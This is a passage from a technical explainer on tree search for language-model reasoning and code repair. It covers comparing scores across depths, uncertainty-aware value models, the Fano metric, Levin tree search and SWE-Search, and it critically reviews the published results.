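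After each round, the search ranks the steps by the sum of their Gumbel scores and scaled average values. After the last round, it starts again from the new node. Below the root, it distributes visits using a different rule that combines the policy's probabilities with the values.

In a separate GSM8K test with 50 simulations, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Replacing sequential halving with PUCT at the root lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. Halving probably helps because it gives the remaining steps equal numbers of simulations. Under PUCT, a step whose early estimate is too high by chance can get most of the visits, leaving the other steps with estimates from only one or two leaves. In the 24-simulation example, the average for each of the last two steps comes from seven simulations, which reduces the effect of independent errors. Their subtrees may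 also reach similar depths, which would make the averages easier to compare, but the experiments didn't measure this. More simulations wouldn't remove a bias that affects every leaf below one of the steps.

DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists value-guided MCTS among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because text allows far more continuations than chess. The researchers limited the extension of each node, but this could trap the search in local optima. They also found it hard to train a value model good enough to guide every step, though they thought MCTS could still improve answers at inference time when paired with a pre-trained value model.

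### Does it help to know which scores are unreliable?

If errors in the scores cause the trouble, a search could try to estimate where they are large. A score of 0.5 may mean that the policy really does succeed half the time from that node, or that the scoring model can't tell whether the node is good. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, separate the two with a standard formula. When the outcome is success or failure, it becomes

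$$\text{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr] + \text{Var}(p)$$

where y is the outcome and p is the success probability, about which the model may be unsure. If p is known to be 0.5, the two terms are 0.25 and 0. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, they are 0.09 and 0.16. The second term, called *epistemic uncertainty*, should be large for nodes unlike those in the training data.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) give a value model ten small output components, each with its own fixed random starting point. Training should cancel out these random differences where data are plentiful and leave them in place elsewhere. Their selection rule, *Group Thompson Sampling*, draws a random combination of the ten components, scores all the candidates with it and keeps the best one. It repeats this with new combinations until it has enough different nodes.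 A node with a middling average score but high uncertainty can therefore sometimes be kept.

They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy on GSM8K and again measured coverage:

| | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Search with an ordinary value model | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Search with Group Thompson Sampling | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

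With 16 solutions, the new method scores 4.7 points higher than ordinary search, but repeated sampling without any search does equally well. The new method also generates eight candidates for every partial solution it keeps, so it writes far more text than repeated sampling. It does best with eight solutions, where it beats both alternatives. With one solution, it does worse than ordinary search because it sometimes passes over the candidate with the highest average.

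Song and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the PRM on the same node several times with random parts of the network switched off. In one example, a wrong step scored higher than a correct one (0.85 versus 0.76), but its scores also varied more, with a variance of 0.032 versus 0.001.

Two results about *regret*, the success probability lost through bad choices, support the method. In the first, unfamiliar candidates appear at each step with probability ε. When they appear, they cause a wrong choice with probability at least ρ, and each wrong choice reduces the success probability by at least δ. The expected loss over T steps is then at least Tερδ, which grows linearly with the length of the solution. For ten steps with ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the expected loss is at least 0.10. This bound follows almost directly from the assumptions.

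In the second result, the search averages K_t runs of the PRM at step t and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\hat R_t(h) = \bar R_t(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{K_t}}$$

If K_t grows in proportion to t, the loss grows no faster than about √(T ln T). But the bonus is the same for every candidate, so it can't change which one the search picks, and the improvement comes entirely from averaging. The proof also assumes that the average over many runs equals the true value, which excludes a PRM that consistently overrates unfamiliar steps. If the wrong step's score of 0.85 is also its average over many runs, more runs won't correct the mistake. Both results concern longer solutions, so they don't explain why more candidates at a single step would do harm.

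The experimental results are more encouraging than the theory. The search rescores uncertain candidates that might compete with the best reliable one, then divides the budget among all candidates according to their average scores, as REBASE does. On MATH500, it averaged 70.6% across 15 pairings of policies and PRMs, compared with 68.8% for the best competing method. The policies had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and the PRMs had 1.5 to 7 billion. Using reinforcement learning to set the thresholds and budgets raised the average to 72.4%, based on the results for the individual pairings.

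Removing the repeated scoring lowered the fixed-rule version's accuracy by 2.1 to 6.8 points in three pairings. But that also left the search with a single PRM score, while the full method averaged at least seven. Wang and colleagues had already found that averaging two models helps, so the gain may come from steadier scores rather than from knowing which ones are uncertain. Testing a version that averages seven scores but ignores their variance would settle this.

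*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, tested a search that generates more children at nodes where the PRM's scores are likely to be unreliable. A separate model, trained to predict that unreliability, did well on new examples that resembled its training data. But the search that used it only matched ordinary beam search for instruction-tuned policies. For policies trained to reason by reinforcement learning, it made results worse, and more so at larger compute budgets.

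The study suggests that search reaches nodes unlike either model's training data, so the uncertainty estimates are unreliable on the same nodes as the scores. The nodes used to test an uncertainty model, like calibration data, should therefore come from the search at the largest budget it will use.

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* avoids such estimates by cutting the budget where sibling steps are similar. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy that scored its own steps by confidence, this reduced MCTS token use on GSM8K from about 48,000 per problem to 7,000. Accuracy went from 98% to 99%, so most of the original budget had not improved accuracy.

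## How can a search correct for depth or avoid comparing across it?

Engineers working on noisy communication channels in the 1960s also had to compare short partial paths with long ones. In an error-correcting code, the transmitter turns each message bit into several symbols, the channel corrupts some of them, and the receiver must recover the original message. A *sequential decoder* searches a tree of possible messages in which each branch adds one bit. It compares the symbols each path would have produced with the symbols that arrived. The *stack algorithm*, which Kamil Zigangirov and Frederick Jelinek developed independently, keeps a sorted list of partial paths and always extends the one at the top. This is best-first search, and its list can hold paths of very different lengths.

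### The Fano metric

An obvious score for a path is the probability of the received symbols if that path is right. But this is a product with one factor per symbol, so it shrinks as the path grows, and short paths win because they are short. Robert Fano (1963), in *A Heuristic Discussion of Probabilistic Decoding*, added a correction for every symbol:

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log_2\frac{P(y_i \mid x_i)}{P(y_i)} - R\right]$$

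Here n is the number of symbols on the path, x_i is the i-th symbol the path predicts, and y_i is the i-th symbol received. P(y_i) is the overall probability of receiving y_i, and R is the code's rate, the number of message bits per transmitted symbol.

If the channel flips 3% of binary symbols and the rate is 1/2, each symbol that agrees with the path adds 0.456 to the metric, and each symbol that disagrees subtracts 4.559.

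| | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols compared | 6 | 40 |
| Disagreements | 1 | 2 |
| Log-probability of the received symbols | −5.3 | −11.8 |
| Fano metric | −2.3 | +8.2 |

A wrong path typically disagrees with about half of the received symbols, so 38 matches out of 40 are strong evidence for the long path, yet the uncorrected score ranks the short path higher. The metric helps the search because it rises by 0.31 per symbol on average along the right path and falls by about 2.05 per symbol once a path has gone wrong.

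Fano arrived at the correction by a heuristic argument. James Massey (1972), in *Variable-Length Codes and the Fano Metric*, showed when it is exactly right. He treated the partial paths on the list as complete messages of different lengths, each followed by random symbols up to a common length N. A path of n symbols fixes nR message bits, so its probability before any symbols arrive is 2 to the power −nR. Given the received symbols, its probability is proportional to

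$$2^{-nR}\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i \mid x_i)\prod_{i=n+1}^{N}P(y_i)$$

Dividing by the product of all N values of P(y_i), which is the same for every path, and taking logarithms gives the Fano metric. The path with the highest metric is therefore most likely to be the start of the transmitted message. In the example, the long path is about 1,400 times as likely as the short one.

In the correction, P(y_i) accounts for the received symbols that a short path does not yet cover, and R for the larger number of competing paths at greater depths.

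Most of the assumptions behind this argument do not hold for a reasoning tree. The decoder gets an outside observation for every symbol, with known error rates. A policy gets no new observation when it writes another step, and a PRM's score is only a second model's assessment of the same text. The transmitter also sent exactly one message, whereas a mathematics problem can have many correct solutions. Massey's random continuation is the same for all paths, but the work remaining after one reasoning step can differ greatly from the work remaining after another. Flawed solutions can also stay plausible to the end, unlike wrong decoding paths, which soon look wrong.

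The correction carries over in part, for scores that accumulate along a path, such as the product of step scores. In an earlier example, two steps at 0.80 outranked ten steps at 0.95. Adding a bonus of 0.009 per step to the logarithm of the product would reverse that order, but no quantity like the code rate determines the right bonus. An exact success probability needs no such correction because it already accounts for the remaining steps.

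Machine-translation programs of the 2000s built a translation phrase by phrase, and its log-probability fell with each phrase, so they sorted candidates by progress before comparing them. Philipp Koehn's Pharaoh decoder (2004) kept a separate stack for each number of source words translated so far, and compared candidates only within a stack when deciding which to discard. A candidate that had started with the easy words would still beat one that had started with the hard ones, so the decoder added to each score an estimated log-probability for translating the remaining words.

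The stacks sorted candidates by their progress through the input, which a reasoning search cannot measure. Nothing in the algebra problem shows that branch A is half finished after one step and branch B only a fifth finished. Another drawback of sorting is that the decoder can't return to a candidate it has discarded, even if every surviving candidate turns out badly.

### A bonus for progress

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *LiteSearch*, tried adding progress to the score of a best-first search. They estimate it from the greedy solution, which the policy writes by always choosing its most probable next token. If that solution has D steps, the search extends the node with the highest value of

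$$v(s) + \lambda\,\min\left(\frac{d(s)}{D},\,1\right)$$

where v is the value model's score and d is the node's depth. The constant λ sets the size of the bonus.

With λ = 0.15 and a five-step greedy solution, the bonus corrects the ranking in the earlier square-root example. The shallow node, at depth 1, rises from 0.74 to 0.77, and the deep node, at depth 4, rises from 0.70 to 0.82. But the bonus doesn't correct the distortion in general. A shallow node with a true success probability of 0.65 scores 0.81, or 0.84 with the bonus, and still beats the deep node's 0.82. If the shallow scores were accurate, the bonus would introduce errors by ranking the deep node above a shallow node that scored 0.75 before the bonus.

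The experiments on GSM8K give little reason to use the bonus. With λ = 0.15, it reduced token use by nearly 20% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Measuring progress in tokens instead of steps worked less well, because token counts vary more. The default is λ = 0, so the main results don't use the bonus.

Those results rely on a limit on the number of children per node:

$$b = \min\left(\left\lceil\frac{\log(1-\epsilon)}{d\,\log(1-v)}\right\rceil,\;10\right)$$

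Here ε is 0.9. Without the division by depth d, this is the earlier rule for how many attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Wang and colleagues added the division on empirical grounds, so that the search explores widely at first and the tree doesn't grow too fast later. A node scoring 0.3 is allowed seven children at depth 1, two at depth 4 and one at depth 7.

They also thought early scores were less reliable, so they pulled them towards the value v̂ that the model gives to the greedy solution:

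$$v'(s) = \frac{v(s)+\hat v/d}{1+1/d}$$

At depth 1 the two values have equal weight, and by depth 4 the greedy solution's weight has fallen to 20%. As printed, the algorithm uses the adjusted value to set the number of children but selects nodes by the original score, so the adjustment doesn't affect comparisons across depths.

The ablation used Mixtral-8×7B, which has about 47 billion parameters in total, as the policy. Its value model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on the outcomes of sampled solutions. The search can generate a node's children all at once, or it can generate them one at a time and return to the node only if it still has the highest score.

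| GSM8K | One at a time: accuracy | Tokens | All at once: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.7% | 410 | 82.3% | 550 |
| Without division by depth | 78.0% | 430 | 81.5% | 790 |
| Without the greedy adjustment | 78.3% | 400 | 80.6% | 620 |
| Limit of 10 children everywhere | 77.9% | 670 | 80.2% | 1,790 |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the differences are modest, but a limit of ten children at every depth used the most tokens and gave the lowest accuracy in both columns. This fits the earlier calculation, in which each extra child lengthens a detour among overrated nodes. Dividing the child limit by depth restricts these detours but doesn't correct any scores.

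The one-at-a-time version is unusual in comparing a node with its own children. This works well when the scores are exact success probabilities. If the first step sampled from the root is the faulty D, at 0.10, the root's 0.45 is higher, so the search samples another first step. If it is A, at 0.80, the search goes deeper. But if shallow scores are too high, the search keeps returning to the parent until it has used up the parent's allowance.

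When the full method generated all children at once, it got 82.3% right with 550 tokens, while beam search got 80.1% with 2,220. On MATH500, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the version that generates children one at a time got 42.0% with 2,360 tokens, while a value-weighted vote among ten complete solutions got 39.2% with 3,120. These token counts exclude the value model's computation. The results are further evidence that best-first search can work when the value model has learned to predict success.

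Under these limits, if a node at depth 7 is allowed one child and that child is poor, the search can't sample another. The limits also don't correct ordinary scoring errors. In one example, the value model ranked a right and a wrong solution correctly once both were finished, but it scored the first two steps of the right one far below the first step of the wrong one. Both solutions' first steps are at the same depth, so no depth bonus could change their order. To handle such cases, Wang and colleagues replaced the search's answer with a weighted vote among 20 complete solutions when that answer scored below 0.9. This raised accuracy to 84.7% with 990 tokens on average, compared with 84.3% and 2,630 tokens when voting on every problem.

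### A depth bonus during training

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, use tree search to produce training examples for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker compares each final answer with a known one. The search can therefore use checked results instead of a learned model's scores. To choose the next node from the whole frontier, it calculates

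$$F(s) = \lambda_1\tanh\bigl(Q_{\text{parent}}(s)\bigr) + \lambda_2 H(s) + \lambda_3 D\bigl(d(s)\bigr)$$

Q_parent is the average result recorded for the node's parent, and tanh maps it to between −1 and 1. H is the entropy of the policy's token probabilities, which measures the policy's uncertainty, and D is a bonus that grows with depth. The search still uses the standard MCTS rule to choose among siblings.

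Wu and colleagues chose the bonus by trying several on about 1,200 very hard problems. In the table, λ₁ is 0.4, λ₃ is 0.01 and the entropy term is off. A correct answer earns +1 and any other result earns −1, so an average reward of −0.65 means 17.5% of the recorded solutions were correct. The last column gives this percentage for every row.

| Selection rule | Bonus at depth 20 | Iterations | Seconds per tree | Correct solutions |
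|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MCTS descent from the root | – | 209.6 | 1,180 | 9% |
| Whole frontier, no bonus | 0 | 187.7 | 1,088 | 17.5% |
| Logarithm of depth plus 1 | 0.03 | 185.5 | 1,080 | 17.5% |
| Square root of depth over maximum depth | At most 0.01 | 189.3 | 1,071 | 17.5% |
| Depth itself | 0.20 | 85.7 | 481 | 12% |

They adopted the square-root bonus and credited it with significant computational savings. Compared with no bonus, however, it cut the time per tree by less than 2%, while the standard deviation between trees was around 9%. The bonus proportional to depth cut the time by more than half, but it also cut the share of correct solutions by about a third.

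The size of the other terms explains why the square root had so little effect. After each round, the search passes a result back along one solution and multiplies it at step i of l by i/l, or by 0.1 if i/l is smaller. After one failed 20-step solution, the node at depth 2 has a value of −0.1 and the node at depth 18 has −0.9. Their children therefore get quality terms of about −0.04 and −0.29, a difference of 0.25 favouring the shallower node's children. A depth bonus of at most 0.01 can't offset this, but one of 0.20 nearly can. The weights i/l therefore make the quality term depend on depth too, and the depth bonus counteracts this effect after a failure.

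The more useful result is that selecting across the whole frontier nearly doubled the share of correct solutions, without any depth bonus. In a separate ablation, adding frontier selection to the training procedure raised the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 62.32% to 62.95%. The policy answered the benchmark questions without search, so these figures measure the quality of the training examples, not how well frontier selection would guide a search on new problems.

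Outside training, the method would need a checker that can judge answers during the search. It also has a weakness at nodes the search hasn't explored. All children of one parent share the same quality term, so they have equal priority when the entropy term is off, even if one contains an obvious mistake.

### Scores relative to the parent

Another kind of correction asks how much the latest step has helped. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, apply it in a method called Budget-Aware Value Tree Search. A language model both proposes the next step and, with a different prompt, judges the change it makes. If the judgment is Δ, the new node n′ gets its parent's value plus that change:

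$$V(n') = \Phi\bigl(V(n)+\Delta\bigr)$$

Φ keeps the result on a fixed scale from 1 to 10. The root starts at 1, and Δ is a whole number between −4 and +4. The prompt specifies a Δ of −1 or lower for a step that brings no meaningful gain, so a branch that keeps restating the problem loses value.

Li and colleagues chose relative scores because language models tend to overrate their own work when they score it in absolute terms. But these scores add up to an absolute value, as summed advantages do, and their errors accumulate too. The search uses this value to compare nodes at different depths, so a judge that scores every step half a point too high puts a ten-step path five points too high. The prompt partly guards against this by including the previous value and describing what each level of the scale should mean, so a judge that rates an 8 as too high can answer −1 to lower it.

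The limits on Δ also make scores depend on depth. A node at depth 1 can't score above 5, even if its first step settles the question, but a node at depth 2 can score 9.

The search then divides the values by 10 and samples a node from the whole pool of candidates, with probability proportional to

$$V(n)^{1/r}$$

where r is the fraction of the budget that remains. With the full budget, a node at 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as a node at 0.4. With a quarter of the budget left, the odds are 16 to 1. Multiplying every value by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, but taking square roots would reduce the 16 to 4, so the rule depends on more than the order of the scores.

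The tests used questions that require several web-style searches, not mathematics or code. The table shows the share of answers that matched exactly, averaged over four question sets, for a 20-billion-parameter model limited to ten searches per question.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Parallel attempts with a majority vote | 26.8% |
| Tree with random node selection | 21.5% |
| Tree with step values | 30.9% |
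| Tree with step values and the budget exponent | 38.8% |

The values help, and so does concentrating on the best nodes as the budget runs out. But no version uses absolute scores from the judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether relative scoring contributed anything.

Li and colleagues present the exponent as principled and prove that a large enough budget makes the search reach an answer with any desired probability. The proof assumes that a path exists on which every step raises the value by at least a fixed amount, and it doesn't guarantee that the answer will be right. The required budget is also far from practical. If each good step gains one point, the pool holds at most 20 nodes and the exponent stays at 1, the bound requires about 3,900 extensions to guarantee an answer with 95% probability. The experiments allowed between 5 and 20 searches.

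Corrections of this kind adjust scores that a model has already produced, whereas TD(λ) training and recalibration from a node's text try to make the model produce comparable scores. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) has a similar aim. It points out that beam search has to rank both continuations of the same partial solution and different solutions, and it trains one score for both, the probability of reaching the correct answer given the steps so far. In beam search on MATH500 and a Chinese exam set, the resulting model gave the highest accuracy with Qwen policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and in most cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. These searches compared partial solutions at equal depth, so they don't test the score across depths.

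### Equal blocks of long reasoning

Depth is hard to define for models that reason at length, since a solution may run to thousands of lines. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divide solutions into blocks of 4,096 tokens instead of steps and compare partial solutions after each block. Their search generates two one-block continuations of each partial solution and keeps the better half of all the results. It then takes a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their values.

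Unfinished solutions with the same token count also have the same remaining token budget, which equal step counts don't guarantee. This matters because the value model learned from solutions that were correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit. Its score is the probability that a solution will end up correct, so it includes the risk of running out of tokens.

The value model has 1.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it on 2.5 million completions of partial solutions to about 45,000 problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model of the same size, wrote all the completions. It also served as the policy when they tested the value model on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American school competitions, AIME and HMMT, with a budget equal to 256 solutions per problem.

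| Scoring model | Search, then weighted vote | Weighted vote only |
|---|---|---|
| Their value model, 1.5B | 45.7% | 43.2% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B | 40.2% | 39.8% |

An unweighted majority vote got 39.7%. The search added 2.5 points to the weighted vote with the new value model and almost nothing with the PRMs, which were trained on much shorter solutions. When the search picked blocks at random but kept the same final vote, it did worse than value-guided selection at every budget. This is good evidence that scores in the middle of a solution can be useful when the solutions have the same length.

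The gain shrank with stronger policies. With half the budget, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 56.4% using search and 50.5% using a majority vote. With a quarter of the budget, a 14-billion-parameter policy scored 61.0% using search and 59.6% using a majority vote, and on AIME 2025 search scored 7.4 points lower than the vote. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning differs too much from the value model's training data.

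On AIME 2024, blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at all three budgets, among sizes from 16 to 16,384. Solutions found by the search average about 11,200 tokens, so a typical one spans only two full blocks and part of a third. With 16-token blocks, the search would make about 700 selections per solution, and a noisy score could discard a good branch at any of them.

Large blocks make the search slow to react, because an error near the start of a block wastes the rest of its 4,096 tokens. The search also can't return to a branch it has dropped. At larger budgets, it reduces this risk by running several independent trees and comparing their results only in the final vote. That vote is the only step that still compares scores across solutions of different lengths. Search showed no similar advantage when the answer came from the highest-valued solution alone, so pooling the scores may be safer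 than relying on the highest one.

### Scores measured against a local average

A *z-score* expresses a number as its distance from the average of a group, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{\text{score}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the group's average and σ its standard deviation. If the group consists of nodes at one depth, the z-scores cancel any linear distortion peculiar to that depth. For the four first steps of the algebra problem, the true probabilities give z-scores of 1.30, 0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. The hypothetical PRM scores between 0.80 and 0.95 give 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, which is nearly the same.

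Converting values to z-scores within a group removes information about how high the group's values are overall. Four nodes with success probabilities of 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 have z-scores of 1.30, 0.56, −0.56 and −1.30, the same as four nodes with probabilities ten times as high. A best-first search that ranked its frontier by z-score would therefore treat the best node in a hopeless group as equal to the best node in a promising one.

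In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that beam search guided by a PRM doesn't consistently beat methods without a PRM on long chains of reasoning. They attribute this to "step quality degradation", in which the expected quality of steps rises to a peak and then declines, or declines from the start. Their method uses z-scores computed from nearby PRM rewards to detect the peak, then stops the search. Across several mathematics benchmarks and model sizes, it outperformed both ordinary PRM-guided beam search and the methods without a PRM.

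A falling PRM score doesn't necessarily mean the steps are getting worse. Exact step-correctness scores can only stay level or fall, and a search tends to keep nodes whose scores are too high by chance, so their descendants often score lower. Stopping early may still be right in either case, since a search gains little from scores that no longer distinguish good nodes from bad. But early stopping gives up any guidance from later scores, and it ends the search too soon if the peak is false. It also doesn't correct errors before the peak.

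### Searching without a value model

*Levin tree search* removes the learned score altogether. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, adapt it to language models. The search always extends the node with the lowest

$$\text{cost}(s) = \frac{d(s)}{\pi(s)}$$

where d is the node's depth and π is the probability that the policy writes all the steps leading to it. Nodes at every depth compete directly, and the formula comes with a guarantee. If some terminal node in the tree has cost c, the search extends at most c nodes before it reaches one.

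The proof is short. The cost can only rise along a path, so the search extends no node with a cost above c before it gets there. Every node it has extended then satisfies

$$d(s) \le c\,\pi(s)$$

These nodes form a tree in which each node below the root lies on the path to some leaf, so the number of nodes below the root is at most the sum of the leaves' depths. That sum is at most c times the sum of the leaves' probabilities. The leaves are mutually exclusive ways of continuing the solution, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the tree has at most c nodes below the root. The argument still holds if the search samples only a few steps per node, because this only removes branches from the tree.

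Levin tree search corrects for depth in the opposite direction from Fano's decoder. It expands the node with the lowest cost, which is depth divided by path probability. This penalises depth twice, because a path's probability already falls with every step. Suppose the policy has given each of ten steps a probability of 0.9. The node at the end has a path probability of 0.35 and a cost of 28.7, so the search will first go back to an alternative first step with a probability of only 0.05, whose cost is 20. Fano's decoder gathers evidence as it goes deeper, so it can reward a path that keeps matching that evidence. Levin tree search has only the policy's probabilities to go on, so it spreads its effort in case they are wrong.

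For ordinary mathematical text, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. A step's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of ten 30-token steps has a path probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the bound allows about 500 trillion extensions. Different wordings of the same step also split its probability. The bound is more useful when steps are short and come from a small set of moves.

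Pendurkar and Sharon tested Levin tree search on tasks closer to that kind: rearranging blocks, sorting arrays by swapping pairs, and logical deduction. They compared it with depth-first search in 14 settings, using Llama and Qwen policies of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Levin tree search was more accurate in 13 settings and tied in the other. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, its accuracy was 70.4% on the deduction problems, against 49.0% for depth-first search, and 28.6% against 19.0% on four-step block problems. Depth-first search tended to commit to one branch and quickly reach an answer that was often wrong.

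Part of Levin tree search's advantage comes from using only one query of its budget per step, while the other searches use a second query to evaluate each step. The comparison is fair for a language model that is prompted to judge its own steps, but a small value model would use much less compute than a second full query.

The formula has no depth weight to tune, but the temperature used to compute the policy's probabilities has a similar effect. On the four-step block problems, temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 gave the highest accuracy. At about 0.01, the search behaved like depth-first search and committed early, while at about 2 it spread its effort almost evenly over the tree.

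Unlike block-wise beam search, Levin tree search can return to any branch it has left. But its only information about whether a step is right is how readily the policy writes it. In the algebra problem, if the policy writes the faulty step D as often as A, the search gives them the same priority, even though D succeeds 10% of the time and A 80%.

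## Does searching over code raise the same problem?

A search over programs can run them and record which tests they pass, but a mathematics search without an answer key has no such evidence. Whether test results make nodes at different depths comparable depends on what a node contains.

In a *partial-program tree*, a node is an unfinished program, or a plan with only some of its edits made. Most unfinished programs either don't run or fail tests because a piece is missing, so the search must either use a learned score or let the policy finish the program before testing it. These estimates are hard to compare across depths, as they are in mathematics. In a *complete-program tree*, every node is a whole program and its children are revisions of it. The search can run the same ten tests on a first draft and a sixth revision, so a score of 8 out of 10 means the same thing for both.

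Some systems mix the two approaches. Wei and colleagues' survey of tree search lists RethinkMCTS among the code systems that score finished programs by running them. But RethinkMCTS also has a language model evaluate the work and uses written feedback to revise faulty reasoning steps.

### What a pass rate leaves out

Suppose program X passes 8 of 10 tests and program Y passes 3. X uses a method that is too slow for the two largest inputs, and fixing it means redesigning the program. Y uses a fast method but starts a loop at the wrong index, which a one-line change would fix. After one revision by the policy, X might pass every test 5% of the time and Y 60%. A best-first search that ranked programs by pass rate would revise X first.

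The order would be just as wrong if X and Y were siblings, so the error does not come from a difference in scale between depths. A pass rate measures a program's current quality, whereas a success probability depends on how well the policy can revise the program. If the tests are valid, the probability that X is correct as it stands is zero, not 0.8. Pass rates also lack the zero-drift property of exact success probabilities. Revisions of Y would average well above 0.3, and revisions of X could score below 0.8 while the policy is replacing X's method.

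A value model could learn to use a program and its error messages to predict whether the program will succeed after revision. The search would then depend on a learned score again, and the correct score would change with the policy and the number of revisions left.

Even among programs with a perfect pass rate, the share that are correct can vary with the problem's difficulty. Suppose that every correct program passes the visible tests, but so do 10% of wrong ones. On a problem where 20% of the policy's programs are correct, 71% of those with a perfect score are correct. On a harder problem where 1% are correct, only 9% of those with a perfect score are. These false passes also stop the search from improving, since the visible tests reveal no errors to fix.

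### Revising a program or starting a new one

Inoue, Misaki and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, designed a search over complete programs that predicts the next program's score instead of relying only on the present one. They call it *adaptive branching MCTS*. Children of the root are programs that the policy writes from scratch. Children of any other node are revisions, which the policy writes after seeing the program and its test results. Each round works as follows:

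- Starting at the root, the search considers every existing child and the option of creating a new one. For each option, it draws a random score from its current prediction for the program that the option would produce.
- It takes the option with the highest draw. If that is an existing child, the search moves there and repeats the comparison.
- If it is the new child, the policy writes a program, the tests score it, and the search adds the result to the records that it uses for later predictions.

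This is *Thompson sampling*, the idea behind the Group Thompson Sampling described earlier, and it makes a separate exploration bonus unnecessary. The search can also add children to a node at any time, whereas Inoue and colleagues' standard MCTS baseline creates five children at once and never adds more.

One version of the method predicts scores with the model

$$r = \alpha_j + \sigma_y\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha_j = \mu_\alpha + \sigma_\alpha\,\epsilon_j$$

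where r is the score of a program in branch j, α_j is the branch's typical quality, and the two ε terms are independent normal noise. A branch consists of one child and all its descendants. A new branch has no scores yet, so its prediction comes from the average quality of the existing branches and the variation among them.

In the earlier example, X would still start ahead of Y, because at first the only evidence about each branch is its first draft's score. Later scores can change that, but the model doesn't account for the order of scores within a branch. A branch whose scores went 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and one whose scores went 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 get the same prediction at the root, although only the first is improving. The order affects the search only after it has entered a branch, when it fits the model again to the nodes below.

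A simpler version groups all existing children into a single option, "continue", and keeps one Beta distribution for continuing and another for writing a new program. Both parameters of each distribution start at 0.5, and each score r adds r to the first and 1 − r to the second. Suppose three programs written from scratch scored 0.8, 0 and 0.2, and two revisions scored 0.9 and 0.7. The prediction for a new program is then Beta(1.5, 2.5), with a mean of 0.375, and for continuing it is Beta(2.1, 0.9), with a mean of 0.70. Continuing gets the higher draw about 84% of the time. Inoue and colleagues acknowledge that this update is normally for trials that either succeed or fail, not for fractional scores, but report that it worked well in practice.

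The simpler version also makes deep nodes rare, even though the tests score programs the same way at every depth. To reach a deep program, the search must choose "continue" at every level. If it did so half the time, it would continue five times in a row in only 3% of rounds.

On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, public tests scored the nodes and hidden tests judged the final program. With GPT-4o, the adaptive versions beat both repeated sampling and standard MCTS at most budgets up to 128 programs. With DeepSeek-V3, all methods performed similarly at small budgets, and the adaptive ones did better only after more than 64 programs. Neurohive's *TreeQuest Framework*, a news summary, reports scores of 40.6% for the adaptive approach and 37.9% for repeated sampling on CodeContest, and 39.1% and 37.8% on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems.

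The comparison with standard MCTS changes both the number of children and the selection rule, so it doesn't show how much predicting the next score helped. At large budgets, one adaptive version beat repeated sampling on all three machine-learning competitions, where validation data replaced the tests. The version with the branch model finished slightly behind on one of them.

### Searching over unfinished repairs

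*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2025) applied MCTS to repairing real software, using the SWE-bench Lite benchmark of 300 issues from public Python projects. An agent, a language model that can take actions in the code, has to resolve each issue without seeing the tests that decide whether it succeeded.

A node in SWE-Search is the state of an unfinished repair: the code as it stands, the parts of it that the model can currently see, and the history of actions. After choosing a node, the search proceeds in these steps:

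- The language model takes an action, such as searching for a function, making a plan or editing a file.
- If the new state calls for it, the program runs the project's tests that are in view. The model can also write tests of its own.
- A second prompt asks a language model to rate the result with a whole number from −100 to 100 and to explain the rating.
- The search passes the number up the tree. If it later extends the parent again, the explanation goes into the prompt for the next attempt.

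Antoniades and colleagues made the rating prompt depend on the type of action after a general prompt undervalued useful early steps. In their example, a request to see a relevant function scored 0 with the general prompt and 75 with the specialised one.

The specialised prompts also change what the scale means. A score of 100 means that a request to see more code is very likely to supply crucial missing information, but for a finished repair it means full confidence that the solution is tested, complete and the best possible. Requests tend to come early and finished repairs late, so the scale changes with depth. An excellent first request can score 90 while a nearly complete repair with a failing test scores 70, and neither score is a probability of resolving the issue.

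SWE-Search also corrects for depth explicitly. It selects the node with the largest value of

$$V(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} + \alpha e^{-\beta(d-1)} - \gamma\sqrt{d}$$

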